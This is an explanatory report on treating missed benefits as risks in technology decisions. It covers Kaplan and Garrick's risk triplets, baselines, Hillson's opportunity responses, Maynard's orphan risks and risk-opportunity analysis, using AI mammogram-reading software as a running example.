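# Treating missed benefit as a risk: threat-and-opportunity analysis of technological transitions

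## What does it mean to treat a missed benefit as a risk?

Risk analysis is the systematic study of what could follow from an activity, how likely each result is and how much it would matter to people. Engineers, regulators and health officials use it to decide whether to build, license or buy something. Analysts usually start from the present situation and list the losses that could follow, which is harm-only analysis. A two-sided analysis also lists missed benefits. A missed benefit is value that would have existed under an available choice but does not, because someone chose differently or an effort failed. On this view, both selling a new medicine and not selling it carry risks.

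The two-sided approach is mainly used for technological transitions, when a new technology changes how large parts of a society work and haste and delay can both cause serious losses. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current example. Engineers, psychologists, moral philosophers and writers on technology policy have each contributed parts of the approach, which has no standard name.

A health service deciding whether to adopt an AI system for reading cancer scans faces most of the difficulties. Suppose its breast screening programme invites women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) check the scans for signs of cancer. A vendor offers software that would do part of the checking.

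### Hazard, exposure, probability and consequence

A hazard is a source of possible harm. For the screening service, one hazard is a flaw in the software that makes it overlook a certain kind of tumour. Exposure means being subject to that source: a woman whose scan goes through the software has it, and a woman whose scan goes only to radiologists does not. Probability is a numerical measure of uncertainty, and consequences are the effects on whatever people value, such as life, health or money. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, combine the four in one of several measures they offer:

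expected damage = P(hazard) × P(exposure | hazard) × E[damage | hazard and exposure]

The upright bar means "given", and E stands for the average amount, weighted by probability. If nobody switches the flawed software on, the middle term is zero and so is the product.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky and crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is not, because the liner provides more safeguards against the same hazard. They also counted awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't. A radiologist who knows which tumours the software tends to overlook protects patients in the same way.

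An opportunity is the counterpart of a hazard. It is an uncertain event or condition that would increase value if it occurred. The same software can be a source of both, since it might miss one tumour and detect another that a tired clinician would have missed.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk analysis consists of answers to three questions:

1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
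3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each full answer is a "triplet" of a scenario s, its probability p, and a measure x of the damage. The risk is the complete set of these triplets.

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the screening service, one row of the table might describe a software update that makes the system less accurate on scans from older machines, and give the analyst's probability for that event and the number of cancers that would be missed as a result. Kaplan and Garrick refused to reduce such a table to probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance. They also added a last row for scenarios nobody has thought of, so that the analyst has to estimate the probability that one of them will happen.

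That last row was a reply to critics of a well-known study of nuclear reactor accidents. The critics argued that every list of scenarios is incomplete and shouldn't be trusted, and implied that nobody should build reactors. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the lists are incomplete but rejected the conclusion about reactors. Any alternative, including doing nothing, also needs a risk analysis, and that analysis will be incomplete too. The health service therefore needs a separate table for "carry on as we are", with rows for radiologists who retire without successors and for cancers that overworked readers miss.

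They also hold that no risk is acceptable on its own. A sensible person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and chooses among options by comparing the costs, benefits and risks of each.

Kaplan and Garrick did not call a missed benefit a risk. In their example, a rich relative has died and left you everything, and the auditors are still working out whether that means one million dollars or two. You are uncertain, but they wrote that you would hardly say you face a risk, because risk requires some loss or damage. Yoe's *Primer on Risk Analysis* does count an uncertain gain as a risk, because failing to receive it is the adverse consequence, though he concedes that people probably don't talk of "risking" an inheritance or a promotion.

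Definitions still differ on whether "risk" includes possible benefits. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, ties risk to the possibility of negative outcomes, and the British product-safety regulator OPSS uses "risk" for events that can do harm and "opportunity" for events that can do good. The international standard's definition, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, is broad enough to cover both. The word probably matters less than the information the decision-maker receives. In Kaplan and Garrick's scheme, the decision-maker considers the benefits alongside the risk table. If the harms are described with scenarios and probabilities but the benefits only in a paragraph of enthusiasm, the two are hard to compare fairly. Treating a missed benefit as a risk helps because the analyst then has to answer the same three questions about it: what can happen, how likely it is,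 and what the consequences would be.

### The baseline inside "go wrong"

An outcome can only be said to go wrong in comparison with some other outcome. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) advised writing a very clear description of S₀, the "as planned" or "success" scenario, before listing any risks. Every risk scenario departs from S₀ at some initiating event and continues to an end state. In an animal test of a chemical, for example, S₀ is that the animal stays healthy, and the departure is that it falls ill.

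S₀ works as a baseline, the situation against which an analyst measures a gain or a loss. Write V(b) for the value of the baseline and V(o) for the value of the outcome. Then

loss = V(b) − V(o)

and a negative loss is a gain. Say the service turns the software down and screening carries on exactly as before. With today's service as the baseline, the two values are equal and the loss is zero. With the baseline at the better service that the software would have made possible, V(b) is higher, V(o) has not moved, and a loss appears. No extra patient has fallen ill between the two calculations. The subtraction simply starts from a higher place.

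| What happens | Measured from today's service | Measured from the service that was achievable |
|---|---|---|
| The service declines the software and screening stays as it is | No loss | Loss of the earlier detection and the reading time the software would have brought |
| The service adopts the software late | No loss at first, then a gain | Loss for the women it screens in the meantime |
| The service adopts it and nothing improves | The money and effort spent, plus any new harm | The same, plus the benefits that never came |
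| The service adopts it and readers overlook more cancers | A loss | A larger loss |

(When the baseline is the best choice available in the same circumstances, decision theorists call the gap regret.)

Andrew Maynard, who directs the Risk Innovation Lab at Arizona State University, takes a similar view by defining risk as a threat to value, meaning anything that could reduce value people have now or prevent value they could have later. Maynard (2016), in *Let's ask a different question*, gives the example of self-driving cars. If they could eventually prevent many road deaths, then not developing them threatens something people value. Maynard (2016), in *Thinking innovatively about the risks of tech innovation*, also includes intangible value such as professional standing and a sense of worth, both of which a radiologist might feel the software endangers. He has since applied the same idea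 of existing and future value to AI, according to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024). The New Zealand Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor (2021) made a milder version of this argument to government readers, saying that a society which wants to progress must also consider "the upside of uncertainty".

Changing the baseline, or reference point, can change how people judge an outcome. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people judge fairly small outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, such as the status quo, and seldom as total states of wealth. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, lists other possible reference points, including goals and recent expectations, so the same sum can be a gain to someone who expected less and a loss to someone who expected more. People also weigh losses more heavily than gains.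 Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, reported that a change of reference point often reverses people's preferences. An advocate who speaks of lives lost to delay and an opponent who speaks of new dangers to patients may be using the same forecasts, so analysts have good reason to state the baseline before the results.

"Achievable" also needs a firm definition, covering only what an available choice would have produced. Otherwise, every imaginable benefit becomes a loss. Interval cancers, which doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, show how easily an analyst can set the baseline too high. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of women with such cancers. They judged some of the cancers to have been visible, but classed the largest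 single group as true negatives, and an AI model marked the right place in only a minority of all the cases. An analyst who blamed every interval cancer on the decision not to buy software would be using a baseline that no real service could have met. Counting a tumour found earlier as both a gain from adopting the software and a loss from declining it would also count the same benefit twice.

Philosophers have raised a deeper objection. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as a main contender in the literature on harm. On this account, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, which is close to the achievable baseline applied to one person. In Ben Bradley's counterexample, which the article *Harm* discusses, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but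 then keeps them for himself. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, yet it seems implausible that Batman has harmed him rather than merely failed to benefit him. A health service that declines to buy software could likewise argue that it has only failed to benefit its patients.

The plea is a good defence against blame. But Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, separates harm from harming. Unruh rejects the counterfactual account and counts two things as harm, a loss of well-being compared with before and the presence of ill-being. Robin suffers neither when he doesn't get the golf clubs. A woman whose cancer grows unnoticed may suffer both, whether or not the health service harmed her. The golf clubs example is therefore a reason not to call every missed improvement a harm, but a much weaker reason not to count undetected disease as one. Two-sided analysis only has to claim that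 value is missing, and whether anyone did wrong by withholding it is a separate argument.

Alastair Norcross would stop saying simply that an act harms someone, and say only that it leaves the person worse off than one alternative would and better off than another would. Eggleston defends the simple statement against him in *Some Acts Really Harm*. Whoever is right about harm, analysts are safer using Norcross's comparisons, because these name the alternative. Comparison with an alternative is also needed in computing, where Richens, Beard and Thompson showed in *Counterfactual harm* that a definition of harm based only on what actually happened cannot identify the harmful actions in certain scenarios.

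### Refused, delayed, or failing to appear

People use the phrase "missed benefit" for three different events, and arguments about technology often slide from one to another.

The service refuses a benefit when it never adopts the software. The loss recurs with every round of screening for as long as the better option remains available, and it is hard to see because no patient can point to the scan that the software would have read differently. Yoe holds that where a population has no exposure to a hazard or an opportunity, there is no consequence and no risk. Taken literally, this means that refusal carries no risk, because refusing removes the exposure. We can avoid this problem by analysing the choice instead of the device, as Kaplan and Garrick did when they applied their questions to "a certain course of action (or inaction)".

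A benefit is delayed when the service adopts the software later than it could have. The people who needed the software in the meantime bear the loss, and a woman whose cancer becomes untreatable during the wait is no better off than if the service had refused it. Waiting can also have benefits, such as trial results or a version with fewer faults, and a fair assessment of the delay includes them.

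A benefit can also be missed after adoption, when a service has bought the software, retrained its staff and taken on the new hazards but sees no improvement. Radiologists may override the system, it may work poorly with local machines, or the extra tumours it finds may be ones that would never have caused harm. Enthusiasts tend to overlook this case because the purchase itself looks like progress. It also weakens the common claim that each year of waiting leads to avoidable deaths. The claim holds only to the extent that the benefit would have arrived, so any estimate of the harm from refusal or delay should include the probability that adoption fails. A service that skips local testing shortens the delay but may raise the chance that it gets no benefit.

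People often justify refusing or delaying a technology by the precautionary principle. One form, recorded by Aven and colleagues, holds that if an activity's consequences could be serious and are scientifically uncertain, people should take precautionary measures or not carry out the activity. A weaker form permits regulators to act against a potentially hazardous agent before they have conclusive evidence of harm. Both forms focus on the suspect activity and leave out the benefits people would forgo by stopping it.

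### The scan-reading example

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with most images showing no sign of cancer and too few radiologists to read them. Recent guidelines extend screening to further age groups, which will add to the load. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries already find double reading hard to sustain. Today's service, the baseline for judging AI, may therefore be getting worse even where no AI is adopted.

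Measured from today, adoption could bring these harms:

- The software raises false alarms, and healthy women go through anxiety and needless invasive procedures.
- A radiologist trusts a clear result from the software and passes over a cancer they would have caught alone.
- The system performs worse for some groups of women than for others, and nobody notices for a while.
- The service spends money and staff time that other patients needed.

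Measured from what was achievable, declining could mean these missed benefits:

- Radiologists find some cancers later than they could have, when treatment is harder.
- They spend hours on normal scans that they could have given to women with symptoms.
- Women go through false alarms that a more accurate reading would have spared them.
- The service cannot offer screening to the additional age groups.

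False alarms are on both lists, and should stay there until someone measures whether the software increases or reduces them in this particular service. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, reports that in one such trial, the Swedish MASAI study, AI-supported reading found more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload. Another service may not get the same results.

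The lists show single outcomes, but a service can also get better or worse over time. Slippage is movement from a good state into a bad one. Suppose the software works well for years. Radiologists read fewer scans unaided, trainees get less practice, and the staff gradually lose the skill to check the system. Then a new type of scanner makes it less accurate, and nobody in the department is good enough to notice. Escape is movement from a bad state into a good one. A service with too few readers has a growing backlog, results arrive late, and exhausted radiologists resign, which lengthens the backlog further. The software takes over part of the reading, the remaining staff catch up, women get their results on time, and the resignations stop. The same reduction in radiologists' reading that rescues the failing service leaves the healthy one, after a few years, unable to check the software.

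## Where did the idea come from?

Project managers and Andrew Maynard began counting missed benefits for different reasons. Project managers wanted projects to finish sooner, more cheaply or with better results than planned, and from the late 1990s some of their professional bodies widened the definition of risk to include good surprises. From about 2015, Maynard treated the loss of future value as a risk in its own right, because he wanted new technologies to reach the people they could help without harming others. Project managers measure gains and losses against a project's objectives, while Maynard measures them against whatever people value, including many things outside a project plan.

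### Project managers widen the definition

Older technical standards in Norway, Britain and Canada used "risk" in its everyday sense, for bad outcomes only. *Effective strategies for exploiting opportunities* (Hillson, 2001) recorded how this was changing. A 1999 standard for Australia and New Zealand left open whether a risk's effect was good or bad, and two British standards of 2000 named both threats and opportunities. In December 2000 the Project Management Institute (PMI), which publishes a widely used guide to project management, defined a project risk as "an uncertain event or condition" that would have a positive or negative effect on a project objective if it occurred.

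The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk differently in ISO 31000, its standard on risk management, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". PMI treats the event itself, such as a software update arriving early, as the risk, whereas ISO's definition refers to the effect of uncertainty about the update on the hospital's aims.

Both definitions tie the gain or loss to an objective. Suppose the hospital's only objectives are to install the software on time and within budget. If it meets both but the software finds no extra cancers, the project still counts as a complete success. The missed benefit shows up only if the hospital included earlier detection in its objectives at the start.

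Hillson, a risk consultant who became the best-known advocate of the wider definition, thought the definition alone had changed little. Most project managers still concentrated on threats, and their handling of opportunities was "patchy and reactive". He blamed part of this on the guides' standard list of responses, which were to avoid a threat, transfer it, mitigate it or accept it. The first three make no sense for opportunities, which no manager wants to avoid, give away or reduce, and Hillson thought it unwise simply to accept that an opportunity might arise. One of the British standards did include responses to opportunities, but he found them incomplete and inconsistent.

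### Hillson's paired responses

Hillson worked out what each threat response does to the underlying uncertainty and then looked for an action that does the same for an opportunity.

| Response to a threat | What the two have in common | Response to an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: make the event impossible | They remove the uncertainty | Exploit: make the event certain |
| Transfer: pass the threat, and liability for the loss, to someone better able to manage it | They change who manages the event | Share: bring in someone better able to secure the benefit, who takes part of it |
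| Mitigate: reduce the probability or the damage | They change the size of the risk | Enhance: increase the probability or the benefit |
| Accept: take no special measures, but keep watch | They leave the event to chance | Ignore: take no special measures, but keep watch |

In the notation of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, avoiding a threat sets its probability p to 0, and exploiting an opportunity sets p to 1. Mitigating a threat or enhancing an opportunity changes p or the consequence x without taking p to 0 or 1. Hillson wanted managers to try the responses in the order of the table, and to keep "exploit" for opportunities too good to miss. Under his "ignore" response, the team still monitors the opportunity and may set money aside in case it arrives.

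An invented example shows how a manager could compare the responses. Suppose a hospital thinks its new software has a 40% chance of freeing 1,000 hours of radiologists' time a year. The expected gain is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 hours. The hospital could enhance the opportunity with training, which takes 50 hours and raises the chance to 60%, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 1,000 − 50 = 550 hours. Or it could share the opportunity by offering the vendor a fifth of whatever it saves, and the vendor would send engineers to adjust the system to the local scanners. If that raises the chance to 70%, the hospital's expected gain is 0.7 × 800 = 560 hours, 10 more than with training. A team that listed only threats would not have made this comparison.

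Hillson, in *The double life of risk*, went further and wrote that an opportunity is the same as a threat apart from the sign of its impact. That is reasonable as arithmetic, but in practice avoiding a threat and securing an opportunity are not equally easy. A hospital can usually avoid a threat from new software by not installing it, but it can't make the software find more cancers just by deciding to. One of Hillson's suggestions for exploiting an opportunity is to write it into the project's scope, which commits the project to the benefit without making the benefit any more likely.

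Pursuing an opportunity can also create new threats. Kendrick (2015), in *Project opportunity*, distinguished three types of opportunity management and argued that two can add risk to a project, while the third reduces it. More ambitious goals often bring more risk. If the hospital reorganises its whole rota around the hoped-for 1,000 hours, it has more to lose should the software perform worse than expected, so it needs to review its threat list after every decision to exploit an opportunity.

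### Managing uncertainty instead of risk

Stephen Ward and Chris Chapman, two British management researchers, thought Hillson's side was wrong to keep the word "risk" and proposed managing "uncertainty" instead. In *Transforming project risk management into project uncertainty management* (2003), they argued that "risk" encourages people to look for threats, and that the word had become attached to events when much of what matters in a project is uncertainty of other kinds.

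The difference is clearest in what they wanted managers to examine. Ward (2004), in *Developing project risk management*, listed five areas: how far estimates might vary, what the estimates are based on, design and logistics, objectives and their priorities, and relations between the parties. Hardly any of these is an event. If the hospital's managers want faster reading and its radiologists want more accurate reading, the project can go badly without anything new happening. The disagreement exists from the first day, so it doesn't fit naturally in a register of possible events.

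Ward also set out four meanings of "risk", from narrow to broad. The narrowest covers only threat events, and the next adds opportunity events. In the third, risk is the possibility that variability, from any mix of threats and opportunities, will make performance fall short of what was expected. The broadest adds ambiguity about what the project is for, who will do what, or how the estimates were made. PMI's 2000 definition roughly matches the second.

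Chapman and Ward (2011) made the role of the baseline explicit in *How to Manage Project Opportunity and Risk*, describing opportunity and risk as relative to a "datum point", the level of performance from which a manager measures. Suppose the hospital expects the software to free between 500 and 1,500 hours. A result of 1,000 is a shortfall of 200 hours if managers promised the board 1,200, but a gain of 200 if they promised 800. Chapman and Ward therefore asked managers to distinguish the target they aim for, the outcome they expect, and the commitment they will answer for. A team that confuses these figures can turn an opportunity into a threat, or the reverse, just by changing the baseline.

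Chapman and Ward's process has seven phases. The team defines the project, decides how much analysis it needs, identifies sources of uncertainty and possible responses, and works out how these connect. It then decides who is responsible for each one, quantifies some of them, and evaluates the implications. The team repeats phases where that would help. It doesn't quantify all the uncertainty because a rough range is often enough to choose between plans. If two plans have the same expected result, the manager should prefer the one with less risk of falling short. Chapman and Ward call this risk efficiency.

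Chapman and Ward also wanted to do away with the probability-impact grid, a chart on which teams plot each event by how likely and how serious it is. The grid is popular because it is quick. Its replacement takes more skill, and an analysis that admits every kind of uncertainty could continue indefinitely. They respond by matching the depth of analysis to the stage of the project, which is sensible but leaves much to the judgement of the person in charge.

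### Do organisations record the opportunities?

If the wider definition works, organisations that adopt it should have more opportunities on their registers than others do, and should obtain more of the benefits. There is little evidence on either point. Hillson's remark about patchy practice and Ward's judgement that common practice "lags considerably behind" the best are observations by experienced people who wanted practice to change, not counts. Ward added that current practice often amounted to little more than plotting events on a grid and assigning someone to each. Later writers on project management similarly concluded that years of urging from academics and professional bodies had done little to change what most managers did. They suspected that the formal processes did not fit the way managers intuitively deal with uncertainty.

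*Exploring contextual conditions of project uncertainties and project value opportunities* compares individual managers who think in terms of the business with those who think in terms of the "triple constraint", the traditional test of keeping a project to its agreed time, cost and scope. Half of the triple-constraint managers mistook other situations for opportunities, but none of the business-minded managers did. The researchers also found that every opportunity was connected with at least one uncertainty, which supports examining the two together.

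This doesn't show that a new definition would help, and may suggest that it wouldn't. A manager whose bosses judge her on time and cost has little reason to look for benefits elsewhere, whatever the guide says about positive risks, and may misjudge them when she does look. A proper test would compare registers before and after an organisation changed its definition, then track how many of the recorded opportunities produced anything. Counting entries wouldn't be enough, because a team told to find five opportunities can easily list five.

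### The quarrel over the word

The wider definition started what Hillson called a "vigorous debate" among practitioners. Some used "risk" to cover both threats and opportunities, while others used "uncertainty" for both and kept "risk" for threats. Hillson preferred the first usage, though he admitted that people ordinarily use "risk" only for the downside.

Critics of that usage object that it confuses people in practice. A patient told that an operation carried a serious risk of complete recovery would be alarmed or laugh. The confusion can do more damage inside an organisation. If a register adds good and bad events into one total, the total can rise because prospects have improved, and a manager told to "reduce risk" could do so by giving up the best opportunities. Technical writers had similar reservations twenty years earlier, when Kaplan and Garrick were reluctant to call an uncertain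 inheritance a risk.

Defenders reply that nobody manages a separate list of opportunities. Staff already meet to go through the threats. Hillson (2019), in *Why Should We Include Opportunity*, argued that a common process makes them spend structured time on opportunities too, so that they catch some they would otherwise have missed, and that the organisation doesn't need to introduce a new process.

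But this is an argument for using one process, whatever its name. Ward and Chapman also wanted managers to handle threats and opportunities together, and they dropped the word "risk" for that purpose. If they are right that the word draws attention to threats, Hillson's combined process will keep reverting to a list of threats, which is what he complained of in 2001. The cause could equally be the way managers are judged, in which case the same would happen under "uncertainty management". For readers outside the profession, the safest course is to keep "risk" for losses and make the same people responsible for losses and opportunities.

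### Risk as a threat to value

Maynard's use of the word "risk" avoids most of this dispute. Hillson calls the good event itself a risk, whereas Maynard calls it a risk to lose the chance of a good event, such as a cure. Someone can accept this without changing how they use the word, as long as they accept that there is something to lose.

Maynard was writing about the idea by September 2015, when *For tech innovation to succeed, we need parallel innovation* (2015) discussed a Google project to put disease-detecting nanoparticles in a pill. That November, CSPO's *Rethinking Science, Policy* (2015) announced a seminar on "Why we need Risk Innovation" and warned that many existing tools for assessing and managing risk were hopelessly outdated. Maynard gave regulation as an example in a January 2016 essay, complaining that regulators force new devices into rules written for older ones, such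 as medical devices that "don't talk back".

Maynard modeled his approach on the entrepreneur, who creates something that people will pay for. He looked for the equivalent of a market when dealing with risk, and found it in the people who have something under threat and would work to protect it. A company that overlooks what those people value can lose its product to opposition it didn't expect.

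Maynard called this "more a mindset than a methodology" in a talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, according to CSER. In 2019 Arizona State University turned it into a set of tools through a programme called the Risk Innovation Nexus. The *Risk Innovation Nexus* lists training, consultancy, case studies and a worksheet, the Risk Innovation Planner, aimed mainly at entrepreneurs with little time or money. The programme appears to have since ended.

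The tools centre on orphan risks, Maynard's term for risks that matter but that no one in an organisation owns or manages. For example, the finance director owns the risk of running out of cash, but often nobody owns the risk that customers will come to feel the product is watching them. The toolkit names 18 orphan risks in three groups: social and ethical factors, unintended consequences of emerging technologies, and organisations and systems. They include privacy, loss of agency, reputation and trust, and "co-opted tech" (technology that people use for purposes its makers never intended).

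The Planner is two pages long and takes an hour or two. A firm that sells scan-reading software could work through it like this:

1. Staff write down what matters to the firm, its investors, its customers and the communities it affects. The firm wants accurate software and sales, investors want a return, hospitals want shorter reading times, and the women invited for screening want results they can trust.
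2. They match each of these values to the orphan risks that could threaten it. Question cards help. One card in Arizona State University's *Orphan risks* (2020) asks how changing rules and norms on personal data could affect the business, and leads to six risks: governance and regulation, standards, reputation and trust, privacy, social trends, and loss of agency.
3. They work out how each threat could become an obstacle. Women learn that the firm trains its software on their scans, some refuse to take part, and hospitals cancel contracts.
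4. They choose next steps. One employee takes charge of questions about patient data, and the firm explains its use of scans in the invitation letter.

The third step contains a short pathway from a present condition to a lost benefit, but it includes no probabilities and is centred on the firm. A threat to the women's trust matters in the exercise largely because it can become a threat to the firm. That may be enough for a start-up deciding what to do next, but a health ministry would have to count the women's losses whether or not they affected the firm.

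### A trial with frozen hearts and seeds

The most detailed published application of threat-and-opportunity analysis concerns advanced biopreservation, a group of techniques for keeping organs, tissues, embryos and whole organisms usable for much longer than is now possible. ATP-Bio, a research centre funded by the US National Science Foundation, develops these techniques with partners from business, government, charities and museums. They could bring more organs to transplant patients and help preserve endangered species.

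They also show how a benefit can be lost even when the engineering succeeds, a risk that technical tests alone would not reveal. Transplant services have built their procedures around the short time that a heart stays usable outside the body. If hearts lasted much longer, the rules and routines for matching donors with patients might no longer work, and some of the benefit might never reach anyone.

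Maynard's team held three 90-minute workshops, on food systems, human health and biodiversity. The team invited 18 of ATP-Bio's 36 partner organisations, and 16 took part, sending 17 people in all. Participants had 15 minutes to list what the four groups valued, with 73 suggestions to draw on, and another 15 minutes to match those values to orphan risks. The researchers then grouped the answers and counted how often each risk came up.

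Five risks scored at or above the midpoint of the scale in all three workshops: ethics, perception, governance and regulation, reputation and trust, and "black swan" events, which are rare shocks that nobody foresees. Most of these are about how people and governments will react, and none is about whether the freezing works. Participants in the health workshop connected ethics with all four groups. They worried more about privacy than participants in the biodiversity workshop, who were more concerned about others misusing the technology.

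Ten risks scored above the midpoint in the health workshop, eight in biodiversity and only three in food systems. The researchers scaled the counts within each workshop, from 1 for the least mentioned risk to 10 for the most mentioned, so the figures show how widely each group spread its concerns, not how dangerous preserving organs is compared with preserving food. Each workshop had between four and eight people, so one person's worries could shift the pattern noticeably. The black swan score is also hard to interpret, since the researchers suspected that participants had used the category for anything they couldn't foresee.

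The larger weakness is that all the participants came from organisations that were partners in developing or using the technology. When they filled in what "communities" value, they were guessing on behalf of people who weren't there, such as patients waiting for a heart or families asked to donate one. The obvious remedy is to ask those people, which would also test the guesses.

The team concluded that the method had produced useful insights, but acknowledged that they had not designed the exercise to prove a positive effect, and called for research that would. The evidence shows that busy people can complete the exercise and that it brings up social and political concerns, but not that it improved their decisions. Testing that would require giving some teams two hours with the Planner and others two hours with an ordinary checklist, then later comparing what each group had foreseen with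 what happened.

### The nearest thing to a joined framework

Neither project management nor risk innovation produced a single framework that combines missed benefits, slippage, escape and maps of pathways. A proposal from climate economics comes closest. In *Risk-opportunity analysis for transformative policy design and appraisal* (2020), Mercure, Sharpe and colleagues wanted finance ministries to replace cost-benefit analysis, their usual method, when judging policies meant to transform an economy. Cost-benefit analysis converts a policy's effects into money and compares the totals. They argued that it underestimates the risks of such policies and in practice generally leaves out the opportunities that innovation creates.

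They do not reject cost-benefit analysis. They treat it as a special case that works under three conditions:

- The policy leaves the wider economy, including prices, much as it was.
- Differences among the people affected, and among the kinds of outcome, matter little to the goal.
- Analysts know the quantities well enough for an average to be reliable.

A new bypass may satisfy all three. Replacing a country's energy system satisfies none of them, and the third condition fails in a way that collecting more data may not cure. Some quantities have "heavy tails", meaning that enormous values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A standard example is a loss X whose chance of exceeding any size x ≥ 1 is

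P(X > x) = x^(−α)

When α is 2 or less, the variance (the usual measure of spread) is infinite, and estimates of it tend to keep rising as the sample grows. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite too, so comparing average costs with average benefits is meaningless. Mercure and colleagues add "fundamental uncertainty", where nobody can list all the possible futures, let alone rank them. They therefore use "risk" as ISO does, without requiring a numerical probability.

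Solar power is their example of a benefit that analysts nearly led policymakers to miss. Germany introduced feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for electricity from solar panels. Chinese manufacturers expanded production to supply the market this created, costs fell, and cheap panels became available worldwide. *Rethink 'cost-benefit analysis' to tackle climate crisis* (2021) explains that the standard reasoning about the cheapest way to cut emissions left out these self-reinforcing feedbacks, which eventually made renewables the cheapest source of electricity. Analysts who compared prices on the day of the decision were using prices that the policy itself would soon change.

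In this report's terms, the story describes an escape and the pathway to it. Each step is a condition with a mechanism that leads to the next. A guaranteed price brings buyers, buyers justify factories, and larger factories lower the cost. Mercure and colleagues also describe one mechanism of slippage, which they call systemic risk, in which actions that are safe for each person or firm can together make the whole system collapse. If every hospital in a country bought the same scan-reading software, each might have chosen well, but one faulty update could still disrupt screening everywhere at once.

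They would also stop converting every outcome into one sum of money. A policy can leave the total unchanged while ruining one region and enriching another, and how much weight each deserves is a political choice that analysts shouldn't obscure by putting a price on it. The approach aims to estimate roughly which way a policy will push the economy, because a forecast of where the economy will eventually end up would be falsely precise.

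Solar power makes risk-opportunity analysis look good because we already know it succeeded. Governments have also supported technologies whose costs never fell, though their advocates expected feedbacks too. The method should be judged by whether people using it can tell in advance which subsidy will set off a chain like the German one. In 2021 its developers still planned to develop the framework further and study its benefits for policymakers.

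## Why does conventional risk analysis struggle with rapid technological change?

The standard methods of risk analysis come mostly from fields that study things that change little, such as solvents and dams. Analysts can learn how these things behave and use that evidence to predict what they will do. When engineers replace a technology every few months, the evidence soon describes a version people no longer use. This applies to evidence of benefits as much as to evidence of harms.

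### Four steps designed for chemicals

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, set out a model of risk assessment that shaped how regulators deal with chemicals and pollution. It has four steps:

1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause this harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how much more harm follows from a larger dose?
3. Exposure assessment: who comes into contact with the substance, how often and in what amounts?
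4. Risk characterisation: given those answers, how much harm should people expect, and how sure are the analysts?

Suppose a solvent has leaked into the water supply of a town of one million people (the figures are invented). The solvent causes tumours in laboratory animals. From the animal results, toxicologists estimate that each milligram a person swallows per kilogram of body weight per day adds 0.02 to their lifetime chance of cancer. The townspeople swallow 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day on average. Then

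extra cases = slope × dose × population = 0.02 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 20

Toxicologists found the slope through repeated observation, giving many animals the same solvent at several doses. The dose and the population come from the water company, which knows how much solvent is in the water and which homes it supplies. Scientists may disagree about whether a straight line still holds at doses far below those given to the animals, but they are all studying the same solvent.

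The model is a harm-only analysis. Whatever good the solvent does comes up later, when officials decide what to do about it.

### What fast change takes away

Hazard identification depends on the hazard staying stable. Software for reading mammograms is less stable than a solvent, since the vendor can update it overnight, but it still does one job. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk date from when AI systems were narrow in this way, before frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A general-purpose system can write a letter, search for flaws in a bank's software and suggest changes to a virus, so nobody can list all its hazards by looking at its intended use.

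New technologies also combine. CSPO's announcement of Maynard's 2015 seminar gave the example of AI-assisted biological design used together with gene editing ordered over the internet. An analyst who assessed each separately could miss a hazard that exists only when someone has both.

Dose-response assessment needs many observations of the same thing. If a system makes no errors of a certain kind in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n (from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p). To show that scan-reading software overlooks an obvious tumour less than once in 10,000 scans, a screening service needs about 30,000 scans with no such error. At 3,000 scans a month, that takes ten months. If the vendor updates the software every two months, the service sees only 6,000 scans per version. If it finds no such errors in them, it can show only that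 the rate is below about 1 in 2,000.

Results from older versions of the software are still useful, because one version usually resembles the next. But an analyst has to judge how well they apply to the new version, and can only check that judgement by collecting the data there wasn't time to collect. Trials of the software's benefits can also take too long. Few women in any screening round have cancer, so a trial needs many participants, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version by the time doctors know whether it found more tumours.

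To assess exposure, analysts need to know the exposed population. Suppose the town's population quadrupled while the analysts were writing up their results, and each person began to drink twice as much water. The estimate of 20 cases would be too low by a factor of eight, even if the slope were exactly right. Use of popular software can grow that fast, even though towns don't. People who don't use the software can also be exposed, since someone who has never opened a chatbot can still lose money to a fraudster who uses one.

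Risk characterisation then combines all these figures, including any that are out of date. An estimate can be correct when analysts collect the data and badly wrong by the time officials read it.

### Stirling's four conditions

More data would solve only some of these problems. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, distinguishes four conditions by whether people can agree on the possible outcomes and whether they have good grounds for assigning probabilities to them.

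| Condition | Are the outcomes clear and agreed? | Are the probabilities reliable? | Example from breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
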